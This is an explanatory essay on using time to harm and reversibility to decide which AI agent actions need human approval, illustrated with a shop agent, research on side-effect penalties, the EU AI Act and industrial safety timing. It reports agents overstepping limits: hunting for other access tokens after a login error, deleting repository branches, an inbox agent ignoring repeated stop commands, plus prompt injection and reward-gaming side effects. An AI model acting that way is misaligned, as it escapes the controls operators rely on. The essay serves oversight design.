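# Time to harm and reversibility as criteria for granting AI systems autonomy

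## What it means to give an AI agent autonomy

Time to harm and reversibility are two criteria for deciding what an AI system may do without first asking a person. Time to harm is the interval between an action and the first serious damage it causes. Reversibility is how fully people can undo an action's consequences, how much money or effort that takes, and how long it remains possible. A company that lets software answer its customers or pay out refunds has to decide which actions to review beforehand. These two criteria have become a common way to make that decision in official guidance, academic proposals and products.

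The term "AI agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the computer science of the 1970s and finds that it continues among today's leading developers. OpenAI's definition stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. They share the idea that an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change or read things outside itself. This definition covers a program that reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the delivery date and refunds the customer. It excludes a chatbot that answers one question, as does OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*.

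### Tool calls

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. To act, it depends on tools, which are functions in other software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of operations and the form their inputs must take. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, such as the name of the refund tool with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the operation and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request.

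The operator (the company or person running the agent) can control what an agent does by stepping in between its request and the execution. When an agent requests a refund, no money moves until another program runs the refund, and the operator can put a rule into that program.

### How an operator sets limits

Operators can limit an agent by leaving out a tool, so that an agent without a deletion tool, for example, has no direct way to delete anything. Credentials, the passwords and access keys that open other systems to the agent, allow finer limits. A key that can only read the order database prevents the agent from writing to it, whatever the model requests. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital and media regulator, advises operators to grant only the permissions each task needs, and never more than the person the agent acts for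 has. It also describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, whose payroll agent gets a new authorisation for each monthly run. The authorisation lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer.

Limits on an agent's access can fail if the agent can find other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens that might work.

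Rules can also govern individual tool calls. In the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic distinguishes allow, ask and deny rules. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot create an exception to a broad ban. If a shop denied all price changes but also allowed price changes on clearance stock, the agent could not change any prices. An ask rule creates an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person approves the action. In Claude Code, the user sees the proposed command and can refuse it, approve it once or, in many cases, approve all later commands of the same kind.

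The software around the model enforces these rules. A written instruction such as "never refund more than $50" affects which requests the model is likely to produce, but does not change which requests the software will run. This is why IMDA prefers blocking a tool to telling the agent not to use it. However, many rules match the wording of a request rather than its effect. Anthropic warns, for example, that a ban on the usual command for uploading code to a shared repository will miss the same command written slightly differently.

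### Capability, permission and autonomy

An agent's capability is what it can do, its permission is what it is allowed to do, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person. People often confuse the three. In the shop example, a current model is capable of writing a database command that erases every customer record, but it has permission to run that command only if the shop has given it the necessary tool and key. If the agent is allowed to issue refunds, its autonomy depends on whether each refund waits for an employee's approval.

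The published terminology is of limited help. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space" or "capabilities", although a model can be highly skilled and have no access rights. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from "agency", which is roughly what an agent's tools allow it to do. In its example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has high agency and little autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the two as independent dimensions.

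Feng and colleagues conclude from this that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise just because models improve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data that fit this view. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Both groups had the same product. Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product that long, but a gap this large would be odd if capability alone determined autonomy.

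### Asking every time and never asking

The setting that looks safest requires a person to approve every tool call. Suppose the shop receives 400 customer messages a day and the agent makes six tool calls for each. At twenty seconds per approval, the 2,400 requests take more than thirteen hours to review. A person could answer all 400 messages by hand in the same time, at two minutes each, so the agent saves no time. Programmers have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Approval also becomes less useful over time, because reviewers start to approve requests without reading them.

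Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, a setting the company recommends only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. Anthropic has logged mistakes by agents working outside such environments. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, describes a milder, hypothetical case in which a user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only after the refund period has ended.

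Without approval gates, an error can do more harm than a single bad action because an agent builds on its own results. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure in a supply chain. Later steps rely on the figure and order far too much or far too little. An approval gate at any step would have offered a chance to catch the error.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users, who approve fewer actions individually, interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Software can also review actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have by default run each tool call past an automated classifier, which is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.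 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The classifier makes checking far less work, but somebody still has to write the rule for what it should block.

### Tiers

The usual compromise is to sort actions into permission tiers, each with its own rule, such as allowed, allowed with notice, allowed after approval, or forbidden. IMDA describes one example, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands, or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts until the session ends, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. Users can loosen these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project that involves live systems.

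How much human review a tier system avoids depends on how many actions it puts behind the gate. Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million tool calls from customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a gate only for irreversible actions would stop the shop agent about 19 times a day instead of 2,400. But software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers have unusually good ways to undo things. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Sending those is most of a customer service agent's job, so the same gate would stop the shop agent 400 times if each of the shop's 400 messages needed a reply.

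### The shop agent and its six powers

The shop's agent can read orders, draft replies, send email, issue refunds, change prices and delete customer records. Such an agent is not unusual. OpenAI's guide, for example, describes an order agent with tools for tracking deliveries and starting refunds. Someone asked to sort the six powers in a few minutes, with no theory, might sort them like this.

| Power | First guess | Reason |
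|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Allowed | Reading changes nothing |
| Draft replies | Allowed | No customer sees a draft |
| Change prices | Allowed with notice | Staff can restore the old price in seconds |
| Send email | Allowed after approval | The shop cannot reliably recall a message |
| Issue refunds | Allowed after approval above a set amount | Money leaves the shop |
| Delete customer records | Forbidden | The data may be gone for good |

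The bottom half of the table is consistent with published advice. IMDA lists permanent deletion, outgoing communications and payments as irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint, and OpenAI's guide recommends involving a person in large refunds. Drafting is among the least harmful tasks an agent can do. Reading orders and changing prices are the problematic entries, though both intuitively seemed to belong in the permissive half.

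Reading a database leaves it unchanged but can still lead to harm that cannot be undone. An order contains a name, an address and a purchase history, and once the agent has read them, they are in the text from which the model produces its next request. The agent might put one customer's address into a reply to another, or follow an instruction planted in a customer's message to send order details elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. The shop can delete its copy of the email, but the recipient will still have the address. When Anthropic's model scored the riskiness of customers' tool calls from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, even though only the deployment changes anything. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, but in its manual mode it stops at a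 command that lists running programs if the output could include their environment variables, which often contain passwords. The shop could let the agent read freely and require approval only for sending, as long as it controls every channel through which data can leave. The more email it allows without approval, the less safely it can let the agent read without approval.

Changing a price has the opposite problem. One tool call restores the old price but doesn't undo any sales made at the wrong one. Suppose the agent drops a digit and lists a $200 coffee machine, which cost the shop $120, at $20, and 30 people buy one within ten minutes. If the shop honours the orders, it loses $3,000. Cancelling them, where the law and the shop's terms permit it, would disappoint 30 customers. IMDA says more generally that a change stops being easy to reverse once it triggers a further obligation such as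 a contract or a sale. A price change can do that before any employee has opened the notice. Adobe's merchandising team, which maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, uses an agent to build and check those pages but has engineers review the finished changes.

If the only criterion were whether staff can undo the action, the coffee machine would stay in the permissive half of the table. Adding time to harm moves it, because the loss arrives faster than anyone is likely to react. It is less clear that the two criteria cover the leaked address, where one tool call looks harmless and a separate one makes the disclosure that nobody can take back. Are time to harm and reversibility together a sound rule for sorting an agent's actions into tiers?

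## What makes an action reversible

An action is reversible if someone can undo it, but "undo" can mean restoring a system to its earlier state, making up for an effect that remains, or removing every consequence for everyone affected. An email sent to the wrong customer can be reversible in one of these senses and not the others, so an operator has to choose a definition before sorting an agent's actions by reversibility.

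### Restoration, compensation and full reversal

Restoration means returning a system to its earlier state. If the shop's agent deletes a product photo and an employee copies it back from last night's backup, the files are as they were. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) define an action as reversible if it has an exact inverse, so that doing the action and then the inverse amounts to doing nothing. One of their examples is creating a file and then deleting it.

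Compensation means making up for an effect that nobody can remove cleanly. The idea comes from databases, where long operations can make shorter ones wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long operation into a series of small transactions so that other work can run between them. If the series stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the partial result.

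Restoring earlier data is often the wrong remedy, because other people may have acted on the data since the mistake. Suppose the agent adds ten coffee machines to the stock count by mistake, and a customer then orders a kettle. Restoring last night's database would fix the count but erase the order. Subtracting ten from the count, which is called compensation, would fix it and keep the order. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, formally described how to undo a transaction without undoing others it has already affected. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that compensation doesn't necessarily return the data to its original state, and that developers have to write it separately for each application.

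Compensation also has a weaker test of success. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if some follow-up leaves the world in a state "acceptable under the new specification", meaning acceptable given what the user now wants. The user here is the shop, so a customer who has received two contradictory emails has no say in whether the correction was good enough.

Full reversal would remove all of an action's consequences for everyone affected, including what people have read, decided or missed in the meantime. Hardly any action that affects another person meets this standard, but it is still useful for identifying the consequences that remain after restoration and compensation.

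Experts sometimes appear to disagree about whether an action is reversible because they use different standards. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as an example of an effect that is not compensable, because its definition requires an inverse operation that restores the outside world. Each classification is correct under its own test, so a list of "reversible actions" is of little use to an operator who does not know which test it is based on.

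Zhai and colleagues have two further classes. Irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, have no compensation or only a prohibitively expensive one. "Idempotent" actions, such as querying a database, leave the world unchanged. Their formula for the idempotent class, that doing the action twice equals doing it once, is too broad. Setting the coffee machine's price to $20 twice has the same result as setting it once, but it still changes the world. Even a query that only reads data, as with the shop's orders, can lead to a leak.

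### Four parts of reversibility

Most actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. To judge how reversible an action is, an operator needs to know how much of its effect people can undo, what undoing it costs, how long they can still do so, and who bears the loss. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes a similar list: the time window, what information leaks before the reversal, what further effects the action triggers, and the cost of reversing it. Leaks and further effects both reduce how much people can undo. The list omits who bears the loss, which matters because it is often not the company that sets the agent's permissions.

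Here is how five mistakes by the shop's agent compare.

| Mistake | How much the shop can undo | Cost | Undo window | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file with a backup | Everything except edits since the backup | Minutes of staff time | Until the backup expires | The shop |
| Email to the wrong person | Nothing once the person has read it, though a correction can follow | Little money, some trust | Seconds, if the mail service delays sending | The shop and the recipient |
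| Mistaken refund | The money, if the bank can still stop it or the customer returns it | Staff time and goodwill | Until the payment settles, then up to the customer | The shop |
| Leaked customer record | Only the shop's own copy of the message | Notices, perhaps legal claims | None once someone has read or copied it | Mostly the person in the record |
| Wrongly closed account | The account, but not what the customer missed | Support time, perhaps a credit | As long as the shop keeps the data | Mostly the customer |

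Whether an action can be reversed depends on the setting and on how much time has passed. In miclchen's examples, Gmail allows 30 seconds to take back an email, Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days, and a programmer can reverse a commit (a saved set of changes to code) until it goes to a shared server. This is why no one can place "deleting a file" in the table without first checking for a backup.

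Undoing an action can have such serious consequences that the option is useless in practice. miclchen points out that an employer can technically withdraw a job offer, but the consequences are enormous. A mistaken refund is a milder case. Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, but a shop that refunds $200 to the wrong customer can ask for it back. Some customers will return the money, but the shop shouldn't count on it.

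The closed account is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose the agent mistakes a customer's account for a duplicate and closes it on 1 March, and the shop restores it from a backup on 10 March with every order intact. The restoration is complete, but the customer's right to return a $300 coffee grinder ran out on 5 March, while the account was closed. The shop can compensate by extending the deadline if it finds out, but the backup doesn't record what the customer tried and failed to do in those nine days.

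### Relative reachability

Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, offers a mathematical definition of how irreversible an action is. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to specify that it should not break a vase in its path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) presents a method, developed at DeepMind, for discouraging such damage without listing everything the robot might break. The method penalises the agent for states of the world that it can no longer reach.

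A state is a complete description of the agent's environment at one moment. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all ways of behaving, of the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. If γ equals 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever getting to y. If γ is smaller, a long way back counts as worse than a short one. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

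d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S of all states, and |S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The formula counts any gain as zero, so gains do not offset losses. The agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where the designer chooses the weight β. It can still take irreversible actions when the reward outweighs the penalty. An agent with the task of making an omelette will break eggs, but it has no reason to break the vase when it could walk around it.

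For example, a customer record might have three possible states: live, in the trash, and erased. Moving a live record to the trash takes one step, as does restoring it from the trash or erasing it from either state. An erased record cannot return to either of the other states. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

| From | To live | To trash | To erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
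| Trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With "live" as the baseline, moving the record to the trash reduces the reachability of the live state by 0.1 and of no other state, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Erasing the record reduces the reachability of the live state by 1 and of the trash state by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63, which is 19 times as large. With γ = 1, the penalty for moving the record to the trash is zero, because the agent can restore the record, and the penalty for erasing it is 2/3.

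Earlier methods measured only how hard it was to get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action therefore received the maximum penalty, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a grid puzzle where the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side. The agent cannot exactly undo either push, so the older measure penalised both equally, and the agent took the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it chose the safer push to the side.

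This sensitivity to the size of the damage decreases quickly as the damage grows. Suppose the shop has many records, each either live or erased, and γ = 1. Every erasure halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for erasing k records is 1 − 1/2^k. The first erasure adds 0.5 to the penalty and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005, so an agent that has already erased ten records has almost no reason to spare the rest. The formula also gives every state equal weight, however little anyone cares about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning unequal weights from people's feedback, but left that to future work.

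Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. In the shop, such an agent might obstruct customers who want to close their own accounts. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The 2018 paper therefore recommended comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed damage. Relative reachability with this "stepwise" baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box puzzles.

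Later work changed the measure, its justification and the baseline. Computing reachability between every pair of states is infeasible outside small puzzles. A related method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to four tasks in SafeLife, a much more chaotic test suite, and found that penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

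Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that lost states matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment. A broken vase, for example, can no longer hold flowers. They therefore reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Preserving the ability to return to the starting state is the special case in which that return is the only future task. When each action has only one possible outcome, the new reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

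In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also withdrew the advice on baselines. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They now recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had followed the default from the beginning. This rewards closing the door because the baseline starts before the agent opened it.

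Nobody can list all the states of a shop and its customers, so an operator cannot compute d for a refund. The definition is still useful because applying it requires the operator to decide what the state includes. If the state is only the shop's database, reachability measures whether the database can be restored, and leaking a customer's address does not reduce it. If the state also includes what people know, the leak makes it impossible to reach any state in which the stranger has not seen the address. Discounting accounts for the number of steps needed to return to an earlier state but not for the burden of those steps, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. It also doesn't account for who bears that burden.

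### How engineers make actions reversible

Reversibility is partly a design choice. Zhai and colleagues prove, almost directly from their definitions, that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation, so a better model will not help. Operators can reduce that cost only by changing the tools or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

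The oldest technique is the snapshot, a copy of the system from before the change. For agents, the copy has to cover more than the conversation, because deleting an agent's last ten messages does not bring back a file it erased. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes taking a system snapshot after each turn that modified files or processes. These snapshots restored the local state where rewinding the chat had failed.

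Even the agent's own memory can be hard to roll back. Zhai and colleagues treat it as the easy part, since an operator can always cut off the later text, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this may not be enough. Servers that run language models store intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. In 25 of 63 audited cases, stored results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case. However, an agent that forgets everything may repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) presents a method that restores the earlier state and keeps general lessons, but discards observations that were true only of the abandoned attempt.

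Delayed deletion moves data to a trash folder and erases it after a set period. Saving a message as a draft similarly delays sending it. miclchen proposes a layer of software between the agent and all outside services, which would turn emails into drafts and move deleted items to the trash until a person has reviewed them. The review takes time, and the agent may treat a draft as sent and write a follow-up to a message nobody received. A delay postpones sending but doesn't make it reversible, so the email can be stopped only until the delay ends. Delays can still be very useful. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding outside actions back for checking reduced irreversible mistakes.

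A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. miclchen describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. STRATUS, from IBM Research and the University of Illinois, repairs cloud services. It checks after each transaction whether the service has improved, rolls the transaction back if it has not, and refuses destructive actions it could not recover from. SagaLLM, from Stanford, pairs every step of a plan with a compensating action, following Garcia-Molina and Salem.

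A rollback service offers such recovery to any agent that runs on a platform, but practice lags well behind design. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* calls rollback its most demanding requirement, because every external operation since the last snapshot needs its own inverse, and several agents may have changed the same data in the meantime. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns against recovery that repeats completed steps after a restart. A shop agent that crashes halfway through its refunds and restarts the list will refund some customers twice.

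Labelling tools correctly by how reversible their actions are lets an agent recover with less wasted work. Zhai and colleagues had agents carry out tasks of 12 to 15 steps with simulated tools, such as planning a trip, while the user changed the instructions partway through. Their program looked for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instructions, went back to just before it, and kept all the work up to that point. Over 1,008 runs, the results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The researchers had labelled every tool correctly in advance, which an operator with hundreds of real tools may not be able to do.

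### L3M: an undo limit for every kind of effect

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the most detailed attempt to base permissions on reversibility. It describes a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's requests. The runtime's developers sort every effect a tool can have on the outside world into classes, such as writing files or contacting websites. For each class they declare an undo ceiling, the strongest undo the class allows.

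| Undo ceiling | What the runtime can restore | Example in L3M | Nearest shop equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing has changed | Reading a file | Reading an order |
| Reversible | The earlier state | Editing a file in the agent's own folders | Editing a draft |
| Agent-reversible | The agent's own state, though others may have seen the effect | Committing code to a local branch | Changing a price |
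| Irreversible | Nothing | Sending code to a remote server | Sending an email |

The agent-reversible level separates restoring the agent's records from making people unaware of what they have already seen. The shop can restore the coffee machine's old price, but 30 people have already seen the new one.

A tool is only as reversible as its least reversible effect, so a tool that edits a file and also contacts a website is irreversible. The runtime does not start if a tool is declared more reversible than its effects allow. For file edits, the runtime saves the old contents before each edit, bundles the saved copies at the end of the turn, and restores them if someone rewinds the agent to an earlier turn. Eisenach and colleagues used a computer to prove that a restored file matches the one the agent replaced, assuming the storage system returns what it stored. An edit can be undone only until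 routine clean-up deletes the saved copies.

Under L3M, the agent may by default take read-only and reversible actions without review. This is tiering by reversibility, but L3M also exempts an irreversible action from review if a person has limited its reach in advance, for instance to a named list of websites or code repositories. Sending code to an approved repository therefore needs no review, although nobody can recall the code. The shop could use the same rule to let its agent email only the customer who wrote in. That would stop the agent from sending a customer's address to a stranger of its choosing, but not from including it in a reply to another customer. Eisenach and colleagues concede that not every disclosure to an approved destination is acceptable.

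Amazon's team also measured how much the restrictions reduced performance. On 37 computing tasks with three attempts each, agents limited to unreviewed tools solved 27.0%, compared with 41.7% for the same system with free use of a command line. The sample is small, and the difference amounts to about five tasks. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, though the team had not yet tuned L3M for performance. The restricted agents could still take irreversible actions within approved limits, so a rule allowing only reversible actions would presumably have reduced performance further.

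### Harms that the law never treats as easily reversible

Under the EU's AI Act, an outcome "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible" if it harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This rule is part of Article 7, which allows the European Commission to add uses of AI to Annex III if they are as risky as those already on it. Annex III lists many of the "high-risk" uses that carry the Act's heaviest duties, in fields such as employment, education and migration. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, an online edition of the text, gives the eleven criteria that the Commission has to consider. Point (i) of Article 7(2), which contains the rule, is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available.

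Article 7 applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of point (i). Under the same regulation, the Commission can amend the list for five years from 1 August 2024, and this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

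As a statement of fact, the exception is too strong. If a hospital's meal-planning system gives a patient the wrong lunch and the patient has a stomach ache until evening, the harm to health is gone by the next morning. A defender could reply that the patient still had a bad afternoon. Likewise, a family that receives a wrongly refused benefit two months late has still gone two months without the money. If reversal has to be complete, the exception is nearly always true.

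This defence would apply equally to most financial harm, which cannot be fully reversed either. The 30 customers whose orders for cheap coffee machines the shop cancelled cannot get their evening back, yet the Act leaves the Commission free to treat that outcome as easily reversible. Health, safety and fundamental rights are set apart by a judgement that companies may not disregard the remaining losses there, even small ones. The wording supports this reading, since "shall not be considered" is an instruction on how the Commission must classify a harm, rather than a claim about whether the harm can be reversed.

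The exception is defensible. Without it, the maker of a system that wrongly refuses benefits could argue that an appeals office makes every refusal easy to correct, and leave applicants to get the errors corrected. The Act rules out a related argument in point (k), which counts existing legal remedies in a system's favour but excludes claims for damages, so the prospect of paying people afterwards does not make a use look safer. The drawback is that point (i) treats a stomach ache and a lost kidney alike. The Commission has to distinguish them under point (f), which covers how intense the harm is and how many people it affects.

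Article 7 addresses only the Commission, so it does not bind a shop that is setting its agent's permissions. The shop could still borrow the rule. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the leaked address would count as hard to reverse even if the recipient promised to delete the email. The rule would not cover the $20 coffee machine, so the shop would have to judge that case by how much money it could recover and how quickly.

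## Time to harm and the time needed to intervene

The shop loses more money every minute the coffee machine stays mispriced, so it needs to know how long it has to react. Time to harm ends with the first serious damage, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as serious. Suppose the shop counts a loss of $1,500 as serious. At three sales a minute and a loss of $100 on each, the time to harm is five minutes.

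Five minutes is plenty for a shop whose staff watch sales on a screen, and far too short for one that checks its figures every morning. The number means something only in comparison with the time to intervene, which has four parts:

time to harm > detection + decision + stopping + repair

Detection lasts until a person or a program notices the mistake. Decision is the time someone takes to work out what happened and what to do. Stopping prevents the agent from making further mistakes, and repair ends the effect of the one it has already made. If all four steps can be finished before the harm occurs, the shop can let the agent act first and correct it afterwards. If they take longer, the correction comes too late however careful the staff are. The shop then has to either control the action in advance, with an approval gate or a cap, or accept the loss.

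### The wrong price, with an alert and with a daily report

Suppose the agent sets the price to $20 at 3 p.m., with 200 machines in stock. In one version of the shop, a program alerts an employee after two minutes of unusual sales. In the other, the employee reads a sales report at 9 a.m. the next day.

| | Alert after 2 minutes | Daily report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | 18 hours |
| Decision | 1 minute | 1 minute |
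| Stopping the agent | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Restoring the price | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to intervene | 4 minutes | 18 hours 2 minutes |
| Loss | $1,200 | $20,000 |

With the alert, the shop finishes intervening a minute before the damage becomes serious. If it relies on the report instead, it sells its last machine shortly after four o'clock, and the employee finds out the next morning. The agent, the tool and the mistake are the same in both versions, so the shop can't assign a permission tier to "change prices" without considering how soon it would learn of a mistake. It can allow price changes without approval only while the alert works, and should withdraw the permission if someone switches the alert off.

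The average time to intervene can look short enough even when some interventions come too late. Suppose the employee responds to nine alerts in ten within a minute, but takes ten minutes to respond to the tenth because of a lunch break. The average time to intervene is 4.9 minutes, which looks just short enough, but one intervention in ten takes 13 minutes and costs the shop $3,900. A cautious operator compares the shortest plausible time to harm with the longest plausible time to intervene.

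The example also shows why stopping an agent and repairing the damage are separate tasks. Halting the agent leaves the $20 price on the website, where customers continue to buy, so the employee should restore the correct price first and deal with the agent second. The 12 customers who have already ordered can wait until the next day for an answer, because that part of the loss is no longer growing. If an agent is deleting files, by contrast, halting it immediately stops the damage from growing.

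### Agent speed and the undo window

An agent's speed does not determine its time to harm. An agent that drafts a thousand replies in a minute harms nobody until someone sends them, but an agent that changes one price a week can start losing money within seconds of a change. Speed mainly affects the scope of impact, because a faster agent makes more mistakes before anyone stops it.

The undo window is different from the time to harm, and it can end before the harm arrives or long after. The shop can still restore the old price next month, but the loss becomes serious within five minutes. With a deleted customer record, the undo window may end first. If the trash folder keeps records for 30 days and the customer makes a warranty claim on day 60, the time to harm is 60 days, but the shop had to notice the deletion within 30. The time needed to intervene therefore has to be shorter than both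 the undo window and the time to harm.

### How engineers set time limits in factories and cars

Safety engineers have worked with similar inequalities for decades. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants and refineries, defines the process safety time as the period between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the event itself, if the safety system doesn't act. Engineers calculate this time from the physics of the plant. For example, if a tank has 12 cubic metres of free space when a valve sticks open, and liquid flows in at 0.6 cubic metres a minute, the tank overflows after 20 minutes.

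The engineers then add up the time the response takes. Suppose the level sensor takes a minute to raise an alarm, the operator ten minutes to diagnose the fault, and a second valve two minutes to close. The total is 13 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes the tank takes to overflow. If the liquid flowed in twice as fast, the tank would overflow after ten minutes and the plant would need a valve that closes automatically. Many engineers also keep a margin, for example by requiring an automatic system to respond within half the process safety time. Alarm guidance is also cautious about how quickly people can respond, and commonly allows an operator at least ten minutes. Germany's nuclear rules required automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without staff action.

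The equivalent in cars is the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Engineers estimate it by simulating faults or introducing them into test vehicles. For example, a steering fault that accelerates a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared moves it one metre in the first second, which may be enough to leave the lane. Most drivers would barely have begun to react by then, so the electronics have to detect the fault and bring the car into a safe state within that second.

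Both calculations cover only the time needed to reach a safe state, not the time for a full repair. The plant closes a valve and the car switches off the faulty motor, and mechanics find the cause later. A shop can create a safe state too, for example with a button that takes a product off sale. Pressing it takes seconds, and the staff can then work out the right price without losing money.

The shop cannot be as precise as the tank's engineers. They can measure how fast a tank fills, but how quickly customers find a $20 coffee machine depends on whether someone posts the link on a bargain forum. Engineers also calculate a limit for each fault they have listed, while an agent can make mistakes that nobody has listed. The shop's five minutes is an estimate, so it should have a wider margin than the tank's 20 minutes.

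### The inbox that its owner could not save by phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began clearing out old mail. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog.

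At 6:00 p.m., according to a screenshot, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that. At 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals, while it continued to run commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She took about a minute to notice the problem and decide to intervene. Stopping the agent took at least two more minutes, and the screenshot does not show when it stopped.

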